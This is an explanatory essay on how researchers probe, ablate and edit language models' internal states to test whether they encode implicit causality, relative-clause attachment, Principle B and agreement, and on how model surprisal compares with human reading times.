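A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a word or sentence from a model's internal states. To build one for implicit causality in Italian BERT, a tester would run sentences with many verbs through the model, save the 768 numbers at the blank, label each sentence as subject-biased or object-biased, and train the classifier to predict the label from those numbers. The language model's parameters stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose a label.

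A high score can reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has learned. Davis and van Schijndel's Italian test had only 40 verbs. With 768 numbers per verb, a linear probe can nearly always separate 40 verbs into two groups, even if the tester assigned the groups at random.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random tags to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

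| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large one does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer just because that layer makes the word itself easier to recognise.

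*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too different from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same random tag every time, so the ideal solver only memorises each word's tag. This objection matters less for implicit causality, where the label belongs to the verb and stays the same across sentences.

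Training the probe on some verbs and testing it on others is a better check than a control task. Memorised labels don't help with new verbs, so any reliable success must come from something that the model's representations of verbs with the same bias have in common. That shared feature might still be a broader property, such as being a verb of emotion, rather than an expectation about causes.

### Removing the information

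A probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property such as part of speech by deleting information about it and observing how BERT's word predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, whose weights define directions in the space of internal states. They then removed the states' components along those directions, so that the probe no longer worked. They repeated this with new probes trained on the altered states until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

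Deleting anything from a model may damage it, so they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table gives the results for predicting hidden words, as percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, original | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
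| Part of speech (45 types) | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Type of named entity | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The probe identified phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet removing the information about them lowered BERT's accuracy by only about one percentage point. For named entities, the probe barely beat always guessing the most common label, but removing the information it had found lowered accuracy by more than nine points. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative, because the procedure removed so many directions that removing as many random ones lowered accuracy just as much.

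As a second control, Elazar and colleagues checked whether the procedure had also deleted other information. They gave the correct value of the property back to the damaged model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, so the lost information was mostly about parts of speech, but it recovered only to 20% for grammatical relations.

A small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses the property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the end. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find. Word-prediction accuracy is too coarse for pronouns, so a tester would instead measure the log-odds between "he" and "she" after each kind of verb.

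The directions a probe finds may also differ from those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split that activity into many features, then ranked them by their alignment with the probe and by their influence on the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked highly on both flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting the same number of features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. So if a tester edits the probe's direction and the answers don't change, the model may still be using the same information in another form.

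### A verb bias that affects pronouns but not clauses

Before their work on Spanish and Italian, Davis and van Schijndel looked for implicit causality inside English models in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020). People use implicit causality to interpret relative clauses as well as pronouns. When they complete "John babysits the children of the musician who...", they mostly describe the musician, the nearer noun. When "detests" replaces "babysits", they more often describe the children, with continuations such as "are arrogant and rude" that explain why John detests them.

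The study covered 25 LSTMs trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia; TransformerXL, a transformer trained on the same text; and GPT-2 XL, a larger transformer trained on far more. To test pronouns, it combined 246 English verbs with 14 pairs of nouns in both orders, which gave 6,888 sentences with a man and a woman and another 6,888 with two people of the same gender. In the first set, it measured behaviour by the surprisal at the pronoun. In the second set, where the pronoun fits both people, it measured how strongly the model's internal state at "she" correlated with its state at each noun.

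| Model | Pronoun surprisal | Pronoun's internal similarity to the nouns |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | Difference of 0.02 bits, judged spurious | No effect |
| TransformerXL | Effect on subject pronouns only | Effect on similarity to the object only, in layers 12–18 |
| GPT-2 XL | Effect on both, as in people | Effect on similarity to the subject only, in layers 15–47 |

To test which noun a clause is taken to describe, Davis and van Schijndel adapted two experiments with people, which gave 112 sentence openings and 192 test sentences such as "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who was/were". Here "was" should be less surprising after "scolded" than after "studied with", because "was" makes the clause about the chef. No model's next-word predictions showed a significant effect of the verb in either experiment, and all the models strongly preferred the nearer noun ("aristocrats" in this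 example). But in both transformers, a verb like "scolded" made the internal state at "who" more similar to the state at the first noun ("chef").

An ordinary recency bias is a poor explanation for the missing effect because, as with pronouns, it would make "was" more surprising after both verbs and leave the difference between them nearly unchanged. Either the information didn't reach the prediction, or its effect was too small for the test to detect. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. GPT-2 XL preferred the first noun in 23% of sentences with an implicit-causality verb and 9% of the others, a difference in the same direction as in humans, and the 192 sentences came from only 12 pairs. For TransformerXL, the figures were 25% and 27%, so there is no sign of the effect.

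Davis and van Schijndel also found that the trace disappeared in the final layers, along with the distinction between a noun that agreed with "was" and one that didn't. They concluded that a preference for nearby nouns dominates there. But the final layers of a language model prepare the prediction of the *next* word, and whether the subject is singular or plural has little effect on what comes after "was". A model could therefore lose this distinction in its final layers even if it had used it correctly when predicting "was".

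Correlation between states is weaker evidence than a probe tested on new verbs, because it doesn't separate the verb's bias from the other differences between "scolded" and "studied with". It also doesn't test what happens when the states are changed. The study supports the claim that the verb affects the transformers' internal states, but leaves open whether the affected part of those states guides how they handle pronouns.

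### Learning a feature before preferring it

A model may also encode a feature but rely on a cruder one when it could use either. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how this changes with the amount of training text. They trained three versions of RoBERTa on each of four amounts, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and included the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

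They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted two rules at once. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained "the", while those in the second class had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters, to make 20 tasks. The score ran from 1, for always following the linguistic rule, to −1, for always following the surface one.

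A preference for the surface rule means little if the model can't recognise the linguistic feature. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the models on each feature alone and tested them on new sentence patterns, and on new words where the feature depended on vocabulary. Most models did almost perfectly, including those trained on only a million words. The exceptions were recognising adjectives and distinguishing "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep", where models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly. (Because this control fine-tunes the whole model, it shows that the feature is easy to learn from what the model has, which is slightly less than a probe of a fixed model would show.)

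In the ambiguous tasks, only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic rule at all regularly, and even it often followed the surface one. The researchers then replaced a small share of the training examples with ones that only the linguistic rule fitted. Models trained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule when that share was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. Models trained on a million words never fully switched. In many cases, models could recognise the linguistic features after a few million words at most, but it took billions before they relied on them over surface features.

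Those amounts are specific to RoBERTa in 2020, not a general threshold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports results on the same tasks from a competition to train models on small collections of text. Most of these models still preferred surface features, but a redesigned model called ELC-BERT had high positive scores on average, sometimes well above those of the much larger Llama 2. More text usually helped.

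Newer studies follow a single model through its checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small models on about 200 million tokens and tested them on English minimal pairs every 100 steps. The models reached 80% accuracy first on pairs whose crucial phrase had occurred word for word in the training text, and only later on the rest. As accuracy on the remaining pairs rose, the models' internal states also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better. Representation and behaviour therefore improved together, with no long period in which the models encoded the distinction but didn't use it. The study kept only phenomena that showed a significant lag, so it doesn't indicate how common the pattern is.

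*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a much longer gap in six Pythia models, on tasks unrelated to grammar. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, a probe could read the target answer almost perfectly at every model size. Pushing the internal state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, made answers worse in four and helped in one. A probe that succeeds this early and this well may be picking up the wording of the prompts. The null results show only that this direction had no detectable effect, since the models could have been using another.

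Experiments on image generators show most clearly that a model can have a capability before ordinary inputs can bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. Well before the models produced these on request, the researchers could get the right image by changing the models' internal states. The tasks are far simpler than language, but the experiment shows that internal access can reveal a capability that a test of normal outputs would miss.

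### Swapping information between sentences

Removing information shows whether a model needs it. Researchers can also replace it with the corresponding information from another sentence to test whether the answer changes in a predictable direction. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an early version, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find where an LSTM encoded the subject's number. When they adjusted the activity there during processing, the model made fewer agreement errors.

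Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measure both effects on the log-odds between "is" and "are", which they call the agreement gap, G. Let b be "The key to the cabinet" and s "The keys to the cabinet". For some component C of the model,

necessity = [G(b) − G(b with C averaged)] / G(b)

sufficiency = [G(b) − G(b with C taken from s)] / [G(b) − G(s)]

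Averaging C means replacing its activity with its mean over many sentences, which removes its information about the current sentence. Suppose G is 3 for the "key" sentence and −3 for the "keys" sentence. If averaging C in the "key" sentence lowers G from 3 to 1, C's necessity is 2/3, or about 67%. If copying C's activity from the "keys" sentence into the "key" sentence lowers G from 3 to −1.5, C's sufficiency is 4.5/6, or 75%.

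Yao and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of two Pythia models of different sizes. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. Their accuracy changed little afterwards, but the parts responsible kept changing. In the larger model, two attention heads (components that copy information from earlier words) controlled agreement at first, and a different head did later. The number of neurons needed at the subject to account for at least half the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000. A model's test score can therefore stay constant while the way the model produces it changes substantially.

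The necessity formula needs adjusting for implicit causality, because it works only if a model without the information would have log-odds of zero. The earlier invented model with a recency bias had log-odds for the object pronoun of 4 after "admired" and 2 after "frightened". If one component carries the whole effect of the verb, averaging it brings the log-odds to about 3 after either verb. The formula then gives a necessity of only (4 − 3)/4, or 25%, although sufficiency is still (4 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 100%. An adjusted formula would measure how much of the *difference* between verbs disappears.

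Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, swap information along a single direction and leave everything else in place:

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b and s are the internal states for two matched sentences, and a is a direction of length one. The dot product b·a is how far b extends along that direction. The method searches for the a that best turns the model's answer for b into its answer for s. Such a search might find a way to force any output, so the researchers replaced "is" and "are" with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and checked that the same edit did not also control those.

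One of their constructions closely resembles the pronoun test. After the Italian for "Maria lied because", a model should prefer "lei" to "lui", and the reverse after "Mario". Across 15 languages, including Spanish and Italian, and four multilingual models, directions learned in one language also changed the answers in others, significantly more than in the controls. The transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. But each sentence has only one candidate for the pronoun, so the verb isn't needed to work out who the pronoun refers to.

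### Editing a verb's bias

A verb's bias comes in degrees, whereas gender and number have two values in these experiments. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) developed a way to edit such graded properties. They studied how strongly each of 22 English verbs favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". Like people, language models are more likely to use whichever structure they have just seen, and the size of this effect depends on the verb in the earlier sentence.

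They gave Llama-2-13B several sentences with the same verb and structure, and saved its internal state at the verb of the last one. They averaged ten such states to get a steering vector, and added it to the model's state in a new sentence with no preceding examples. Vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model towards the structure of the example sentences.

Next they fitted a regression that predicts a verb's bias y from a simplified version z of the vector, with coefficients β. In the basic linear case, the smallest edit that moves the predicted bias from y to a chosen value y* is

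Δz = (y* − y) β / ‖β‖²

They used it to reverse every verb's bias, so that a verb with a bias of 0.8 got 0.2, or to give all verbs the same extreme bias. After the reversal, the verbs that had pushed the model most strongly towards "to her" pushed it least. When all the biases were equal, the differences between verbs almost vanished. With only 22 verbs, a good fit alone could have come from memorising them, but the orderly change in the output shows that the model responds to this information.

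A successful edit shows that a model can use a piece of information, but not that it ordinarily does. Models normally shift more towards a structure when it is unexpected for the verb. Adding the steering vectors did not reproduce this effect, although the vectors contained information about the mismatch. Editing that information did change the output in the way a learning account predicts. To show that a model ordinarily uses a verb's bias, a tester also has to remove the bias and see the normal effect disappear.

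### A direct test of pro-drop against implicit causality

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for pro-drop and implicit causality. Boguraev and colleagues come closest. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) located attention heads that affect the choice between singular and plural pronouns in Qwen3 and GPT-2. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) included Italian sentences without subjects. Neither paper tested how pro-drop competes with a verb's bias.

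With existing methods, a tester could look for two directions in the internal states of an autoregressive Italian model, one for the verb's bias and one for pro-drop. To find the first, the tester would use the human scores for some verbs and keep the rest for testing. To find the second, the tester would compare contexts in which Italians use an overt pronoun, such as contrasts, with contexts in which they omit it. The tester would then edit each direction separately and both together, and repeat the edits with random directions of the same size.

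| State of the model | Probe on new verbs | Removing the verb's bias | Suppressing pro-drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-drop lowers both pronouns equally | Above chance | Log-odds stop differing between verbs | Larger difference in probability, same difference in log-odds |
| Pro-drop blocks the verb's influence on pronouns | Above chance | Little change unless pro-drop is also suppressed | Log-odds start to differ between verbs |
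| The bias is present but pronouns don't depend on it | Above chance | No change | Still no difference between verbs |
| The bias is absent | At chance | Nothing to remove | Still no difference between verbs |

Searching for the verb direction in Italian could fail just because its effect on Italian pronouns is small. Boguraev and colleagues trained their edits only on sentences that the model already got right, which is impossible when the knowledge doesn't show in the model's behaviour. In a multilingual model, a tester could instead find the direction in English and swap the values along it between Italian sentences with "frightened" and "admired". If that changed the log-odds between "lui" and "lei", the Italian verbs would be supplying the same usable information as the English ones. This test requires a model that shows implicit causality in English, which rules out mBERT.

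Researchers could also test the 2021 models individually. Italian BERT's estimated log-odds are nearly constant, which suggests that it belongs in the first row of the table, with a weak bias. RuPERTa belongs in one of the last two rows, and a probe tested on new Spanish verbs could help decide which.

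## Gaps that competition does not explain

RuPERTa still showed no implicit causality after pronouns became probable in its predictions, but this doesn't explain why the model never learned the pattern. Research on relative clauses makes a stronger case for missing knowledge, because the researchers also checked what models could have learned from the training text.

### Which noun a clause describes

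In "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teacher that was divorced", either the nephew or the teacher could be divorced. Linguists say that the relative clause "that was divorced" attaches high if it describes the nephew and low if it describes the teacher, because "nephew" is higher in the tree that represents the sentence's structure. Eva Fernández found in 2003 that English speakers tend to prefer low attachment and Spanish speakers high attachment in translations of the same sentences.

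Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, tested whether models learn this difference from text by comparing five LSTMs trained on English Wikipedia with five trained on Spanish Wikipedia. The test uses number agreement to determine which noun the verb "was" describes. It must be the nephew after "the nephew of the teachers that" (high attachment) and the teacher after "the nephews of the teacher that" (low attachment). They subtracted the surprisal of "was" in the low-attachment version from its surprisal in the high-attachment version, so a positive difference means the model prefers low attachment.

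They used Fernández's 24 items in each language and a larger set, which put every pair of 40 common nouns into 40 sentence frames.

| Test | People | Average difference in the models |
|---|---|---|
| English, larger set | low | 0.77 (low) |
| English, lower noun ruled out by grammar | high | 1.15 (low) |
| Spanish, Fernández's sentences | high | no significant preference |
| Spanish, larger set | high | 0.21 (low) |

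The row with the lower noun ruled out suggests that the models matched humans in English partly by chance. In "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", only the boy can be boring, but the models preferred a verb that agreed with "girls". A preference for nearby nouns gives the human answer in ordinary English sentences but the wrong answer here and in Spanish.

This control has weaknesses. Two relative clauses in a row are unusual, and the models may have handled these sentences badly for that reason alone. "Girls" is also the subject of "hated", so a model that links verbs to recent subjects would make the same mistake. The human answer in that row is an estimate from research on a different construction.

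### What the text contains

LSTMs can learn to prefer high attachment, at least in an artificial language. Davis and van Schijndel trained them on 120,000 sentences of a language with 30 nouns and 14 verbs. When every relative clause attached high, 20 sentences with relative clauses were enough to make the models prefer high attachment in new sentences. In another experiment, 10% of the sentences contained a relative clause, and the share of these clauses that attached high varied. In the test sentences, the models always chose high attachment when that share was 50% or more, and always chose low attachment when it was 40% or less.

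The artificial language may have made high attachment unusually easy to learn. Its other sentences included many like "The nephew near the children was seen by the players", where the verb agrees with the farther noun, so the training data gave the models many examples of skipping the nearer one. That could explain why an even mixture produced a preference for high attachment instead of no preference. Even so, the experiment shows that this kind of network can learn high attachment and that the test can detect it.

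Davis and van Schijndel then counted relative clauses with clear attachment in Spanish text. Low attachment was 69% more frequent than high in Wikipedia and 21% more frequent in a news collection, so about 37% of the Wikipedia clauses and 45% of the news clauses attached high. The Wikipedia share is in the range that produced a low preference in the artificial language.

The counts also roughly predict how strong the models' preference should be. If a model matched the Wikipedia proportions exactly, "was" would be 1.69 times as probable when it agreed with the lower noun as when it agreed with the higher one. The measured difference of 0.21 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2, whether the logarithm is natural or base 2. The Spanish models therefore favoured low attachment no more than their training text did.

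Davis and van Schijndel conclude that the text doesn't contain the preference people show when they interpret a sentence. They draw on Kehler and Rohde, who argue that grammar and topic guide what people write, while interpretation also depends on pragmatic factors, such as how one statement explains another. Text records only what people wrote. The strongest form of this hypothesis is that no amount of raw text will enable models to match human comprehension.

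Spanish speakers also learn from what other people say and write, so if that input favours low attachment, their preference for high attachment must come from something else. It might come from an expectation about explanations that a larger model could learn from other parts of the text. Results from ten small networks trained on an encyclopaedia can't rule that out. But the counts show why better word prediction alone might not help, since even a perfect model of Spanish Wikipedia would probably lean towards low attachment.

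### Whether a recency bias hides the preference

A recency bias could still be a competing constraint that hides a learned preference for high attachment. The Spanish models leaned towards the lower noun less than the English models did (0.21 against 0.77). We would expect this if both had the same recency bias and the Spanish models had also learned something that favours high attachment. But it could also mean that low attachment is more common in English text than in Spanish, and Davis and van Schijndel give no count for English.

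Fine-tuning could help settle this. A tester could briefly train the Spanish and English models on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with the farther noun, using no relative clauses. If recency had been hiding a preference for high attachment in the Spanish models, they should switch to high attachment while the English models do not. If both switched, the training would probably have taught a general preference for the farther noun.

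A tester could also look for the bias inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) test whether recency causally affects several models' use of pronouns. A tester could run a similar experiment with relative clauses.

Not every model shows a recency bias in these sentences. Kamerath and De Santo (2025), in *Do LLMs Disambiguate Italian Relative Clause Attachment?*, measured surprisal in two Italian and three multilingual transformers, using gender agreement to show which noun the clause described. With other factors controlled, Italians prefer high attachment after verbs of perception, such as "observe", and low attachment after other verbs, such as "marry". The models showed no significant preference for either noun and no effect of the verb. A strong recency bias would have produced low attachment after both kinds of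 verb, so such a bias is unlikely to have hidden the Italian pattern in these models.

### Larger models

Two 2025 studies of larger models by Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues seem to disagree. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* reports that several models preferred high attachment in French, German and Spanish. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* reports a general preference for low attachment in six languages, including Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Korean.

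In the study that included French, the question was open, and the model had to identify the relative clause and then the person it described. In the six-language study, the model had to choose between two numbered options. The table shows the percentage of high-attachment answers. Where the model was given options, the percentage is averaged over both orders.

| Model | Question | English | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | French | German | Russian | Chinese |
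|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | open | 1 | 48 | 55 | 1 | 54 | 65 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | open | 23 | 88 | 52 | 13 | 81 | 93 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | open | 28 | 81 | 33 | 12 | 79 | 69 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | open | 1 | 22 | 70 | 4 | 27 | 27 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 1 | 39 | 60 | 0 | 44 | 46 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | options | 16 | 26 | 23 | 13 | – | – | 32 | 6 |
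| GPT-4o | options | 20 | 40 | 34 | 29 | – | – | 47 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | options | 15 | 56 | 41 | 39 | – | – | 58 | 26 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages and models. Only the open-question study tested French. The two models that strongly preferred high attachment in Spanish, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5, were not in the six-language study. GPT-4o was in both studies and preferred low attachment in Spanish both times.

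The choice of models can't explain the Japanese results, where GPT-4o chose high attachment 70% of the time with the open question and 34% with options. The question or the sentences must have made a difference. In the open-question study, the researchers also discarded 58% of the Japanese answers and 54% of the Korean ones, mostly because the models had misidentified the relative clause, so the remaining sentences may not be typical. Some of the answers in these two languages were partly or wholly in English.

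The order of the options mattered more than the team's summary suggests. Depending on the order, GPT-4o chose high attachment in Russian 39% or 55% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in Japanese 38% or 9% of the time.

The two studies also use different human baselines for Spanish. The open-question study took its sentences from a 2015 study by Hemforth and colleagues and describes Spanish speakers as preferring low attachment overall. The six-language study relies on earlier research and describes them as preferring high attachment. GPT-4o's Spanish answers therefore count as human-like in one study but not the other. Hemforth and colleagues found that Spanish speakers' preference changed with clause length and noun position, so a tester would need human answers to the same sentences.

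The English results are more consistent. Every model in the table preferred low attachment, and *Missing the cues* reports the same for eight Claude and GPT models. But Gemini 1.5 Pro chose high attachment 23% of the time in English and over 80% in Spanish, French and German. A bias towards the nearest noun can't produce that difference, so at least one larger model seems to distinguish between languages. This result doesn't refute the hypothesis about raw text, because chat models also learn from instructions and human ratings.

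### Plausibility

A tester can also measure whether a model's choice of noun changes with plausibility, as the pronoun test does with the verb. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) did this in Turkish, where people may have no stable preference for either noun once researchers balance the sentences for meaning. In one item, the person who ran away from reporters could be a fashion model or the model's bodyguard, but the fashion model is more likely to run. Plausibility strongly affected the choices of 86 Turkish speakers. Its effect on three language models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, was weak, unstable or reversed.

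Karakaş analysed only which reading scored higher, so a strong recency bias could have hidden any effect of plausibility. Comparing the scores themselves would show whether the models ignore plausibility.

Larger models did respond to plausibility in English. Lee and colleagues used phrases such as "the son of the woman who had a beard", where the son is more likely to have the beard. When the higher noun (here, "son") was the plausible one, the three models chose it in 58% to 74% of sentences, and people chose it in 64%. When the lower noun was the plausible one, the models chose it at least 95% of the time and people 89%. In these models, the preference for low attachment combines with world knowledge instead of hiding it.

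### A rule about "him"

In "Bill told Clark that Robert had deceived him", "him" can mean Bill or Clark but not Robert. A pronoun like "him" can't refer to the subject of its own clause, a rule linguists call Principle B. People seem to apply it as they read. Chow and colleagues found in 2014 that people took about as long to read "him" in "John thought that Bill liked him" as in the same sentence with "Mary" instead of "Bill", so the gender of the excluded subject made no difference.

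Davis (2022), in *Incremental Processing of Principle B*, tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-3, which have between 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters. Davis measured the gender mismatch effect, which is the surprisal of "him" when an earlier noun is female minus its surprisal when that noun is male. If a model ignored the nouns that Principle B rules out as antecedents of "him", their gender would not affect the surprisal.

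For nouns that "him" could refer to, the effect was positive in all four models, so "him" was more surprising when the noun was female. For excluded subjects the effect was negative, so "him" was less surprising in sentences like "Fred thought Amy hated him" than in the same sentence with a man's name in place of "Amy". A general tendency to avoid the nearest noun can't explain this, because the effect was positive in "The book about Fred surprised him", where "him" can mean Fred. The models therefore distinguish excluded nouns from permitted ones, but the excluded nouns still affect their predictions, whereas people seem to ignore them.

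Davis traces the negative effect to the training text. Suppose Bill is equally likely to adore a man or a woman, and "him" is twice as common as "himself". "Bill adores" then continues with "her" 50% of the time, "him" 33% and "himself" 17%. By the same reasoning, "Mary adores" continues with "him" 50% of the time. The surprisal of "him" is 1 bit after "Mary adores" and about 1.58 bits after "Bill adores", so the gender mismatch effect is −0.58 bits. Davis found a similar tendency in the Pile, the text used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

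The negative effect therefore looks more like accurate prediction than missing grammar. A model that has learned that Bill adores "himself", not "him", should give "him" a lower probability after "Bill adores". People may also expect "him" less there without showing it in their reading times. Davis estimates that each extra bit of surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds to a word's reading time, so a difference of 0.58 bits would add about 1 millisecond, which a reading experiment could easily miss.

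The models differed more when the pronoun came first. In "While driving him to school on Friday, Thomas...", "him" can't refer to Thomas, but in "While a parent drove him to school on Friday, Thomas..." it can. Kush and Dillon found in 2021 that people expect a name that matches the pronoun's gender only when the two can refer to the same person. GPT-J and GPT-3 showed the same pattern, while the smaller GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo gave a higher probability to a matching name in both cases. A failure in GPT-2 XL is therefore poor evidence that models can't learn the distinction from text.

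### Right direction, wrong size

Even where the models predicted the right direction for an effect, they underestimated its size. When a name could refer to the same person as the pronoun but had the wrong gender, people slowed down by 63 milliseconds. The surprisals of GPT-Neo and GPT-J predicted slowdowns of about 5.7 and 4.7 milliseconds. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* reports the same problem for many kinds of ungrammatical sentence, where models usually predict the right direction but underpredict the added difficulty.

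The gap is especially large in garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong structure. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first assume that the girl fed a lamb. At "was", they have to work out that somebody fed lamb to the girl. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an experiment in which people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in a version beginning "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal rose by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, which predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds here, whereas a 300-millisecond delay would require about 75 milliseconds per bit.

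One possible explanation is that models can keep track of more interpretations at once than people can. If the correct structure is still among them, "was" is less surprising. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. They capped the number of structures the models could keep, using limits from 1 to 1,000. Keeping only a few generally produced larger garden-path effects, but these were still far smaller than in people. The effects remained too small even when they removed every structure that fitted the correct interpretation.

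Even when a model has only the wrong interpretation, its surprisal at the ungrammatical continuation is too low to match the human delay. The researchers suggest that people also spend time reanalysing the sentence. An eye-tracking study of 368 readers by Timkey et al. (2025) supports this. Surprisal accounted for the delay when readers did not go back to earlier words, but greatly underestimated how often they went back.

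A model that gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong may know the grammar and lack only the extra step of reanalysis. A tester should repeat the measurement with other models before drawing conclusions from the size of an effect. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa and found that they arrive at their predictions in quite different ways. The models also matched people less well on improbable words, and ungrammatical continuations are usually improbable.

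### Errors that people make too

People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are rusty", even though they know how subject-verb agreement works. Comparing these errors with a model's can show whether the causes are similar.

*Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) reports LSTM simulations of six experiments originally run on people. Plural attractors caused more errors in the models than singular ones, as they do in people. The models also reproduced the human asymmetry in which an attractor can make an ungrammatical sentence seem acceptable but does not make a grammatical one seem wrong. But they did not reproduce the effect of an attractor's structural distance from the verb, or people's tendency to use more plural verbs when a collective noun suggests separate individuals. GPT-2 made fewer errors overall, but its pattern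 of errors was no more human-like.

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters. In sentences beginning "The slogan on the posters were", the plural "posters" lowered the surprisal of "were" by an average of 2.4 bits. People also read the verb faster in such sentences. Most of the models showed a smaller effect with plural subjects too, which the human experiment had not found.

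None of the models reproduced the human pattern in relative clauses whose own subject was "officer", with "marines" earlier in the sentence as the distracting noun. People made the same kind of error as before, but the models disagreed with one another. The correct subject in these sentences is closer to the verb than the distracting noun is, so a recency bias would help a model choose correctly. The models' closer match to people in the "slogan" sentences may therefore be partly accidental, like the English match in relative-clause attachment.

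### Evidence for absence

No single result can establish that a model lacks a piece of knowledge. The table lists four signs that knowledge is missing, with another possible cause of each sign and a way to check for that cause.

| Sign of absence | Another possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No preference in the log-odds | The competitor counts more against the expected answer | Test the same knowledge in a construction without the competitor |
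| No change after weakening the competitor | The training didn't weaken it enough | Measure the competitor's own effect again |
| No causal trace inside the model | The search missed the form in which the model stores it | Run the same search on a model that has the knowledge |
| No signal in the training text | The evidence is indirect | Train on text with the missing signal added |

RuPERTa shows the first two signs. For the Spanish LSTMs, the main evidence is the training text, which contained more low attachment than high. The artificial language also shows that the same kind of network can learn high attachment from suitable text, which is evidence that most null results lack. But nobody has weakened a recency bias in the Spanish models or looked inside them for a hidden preference.

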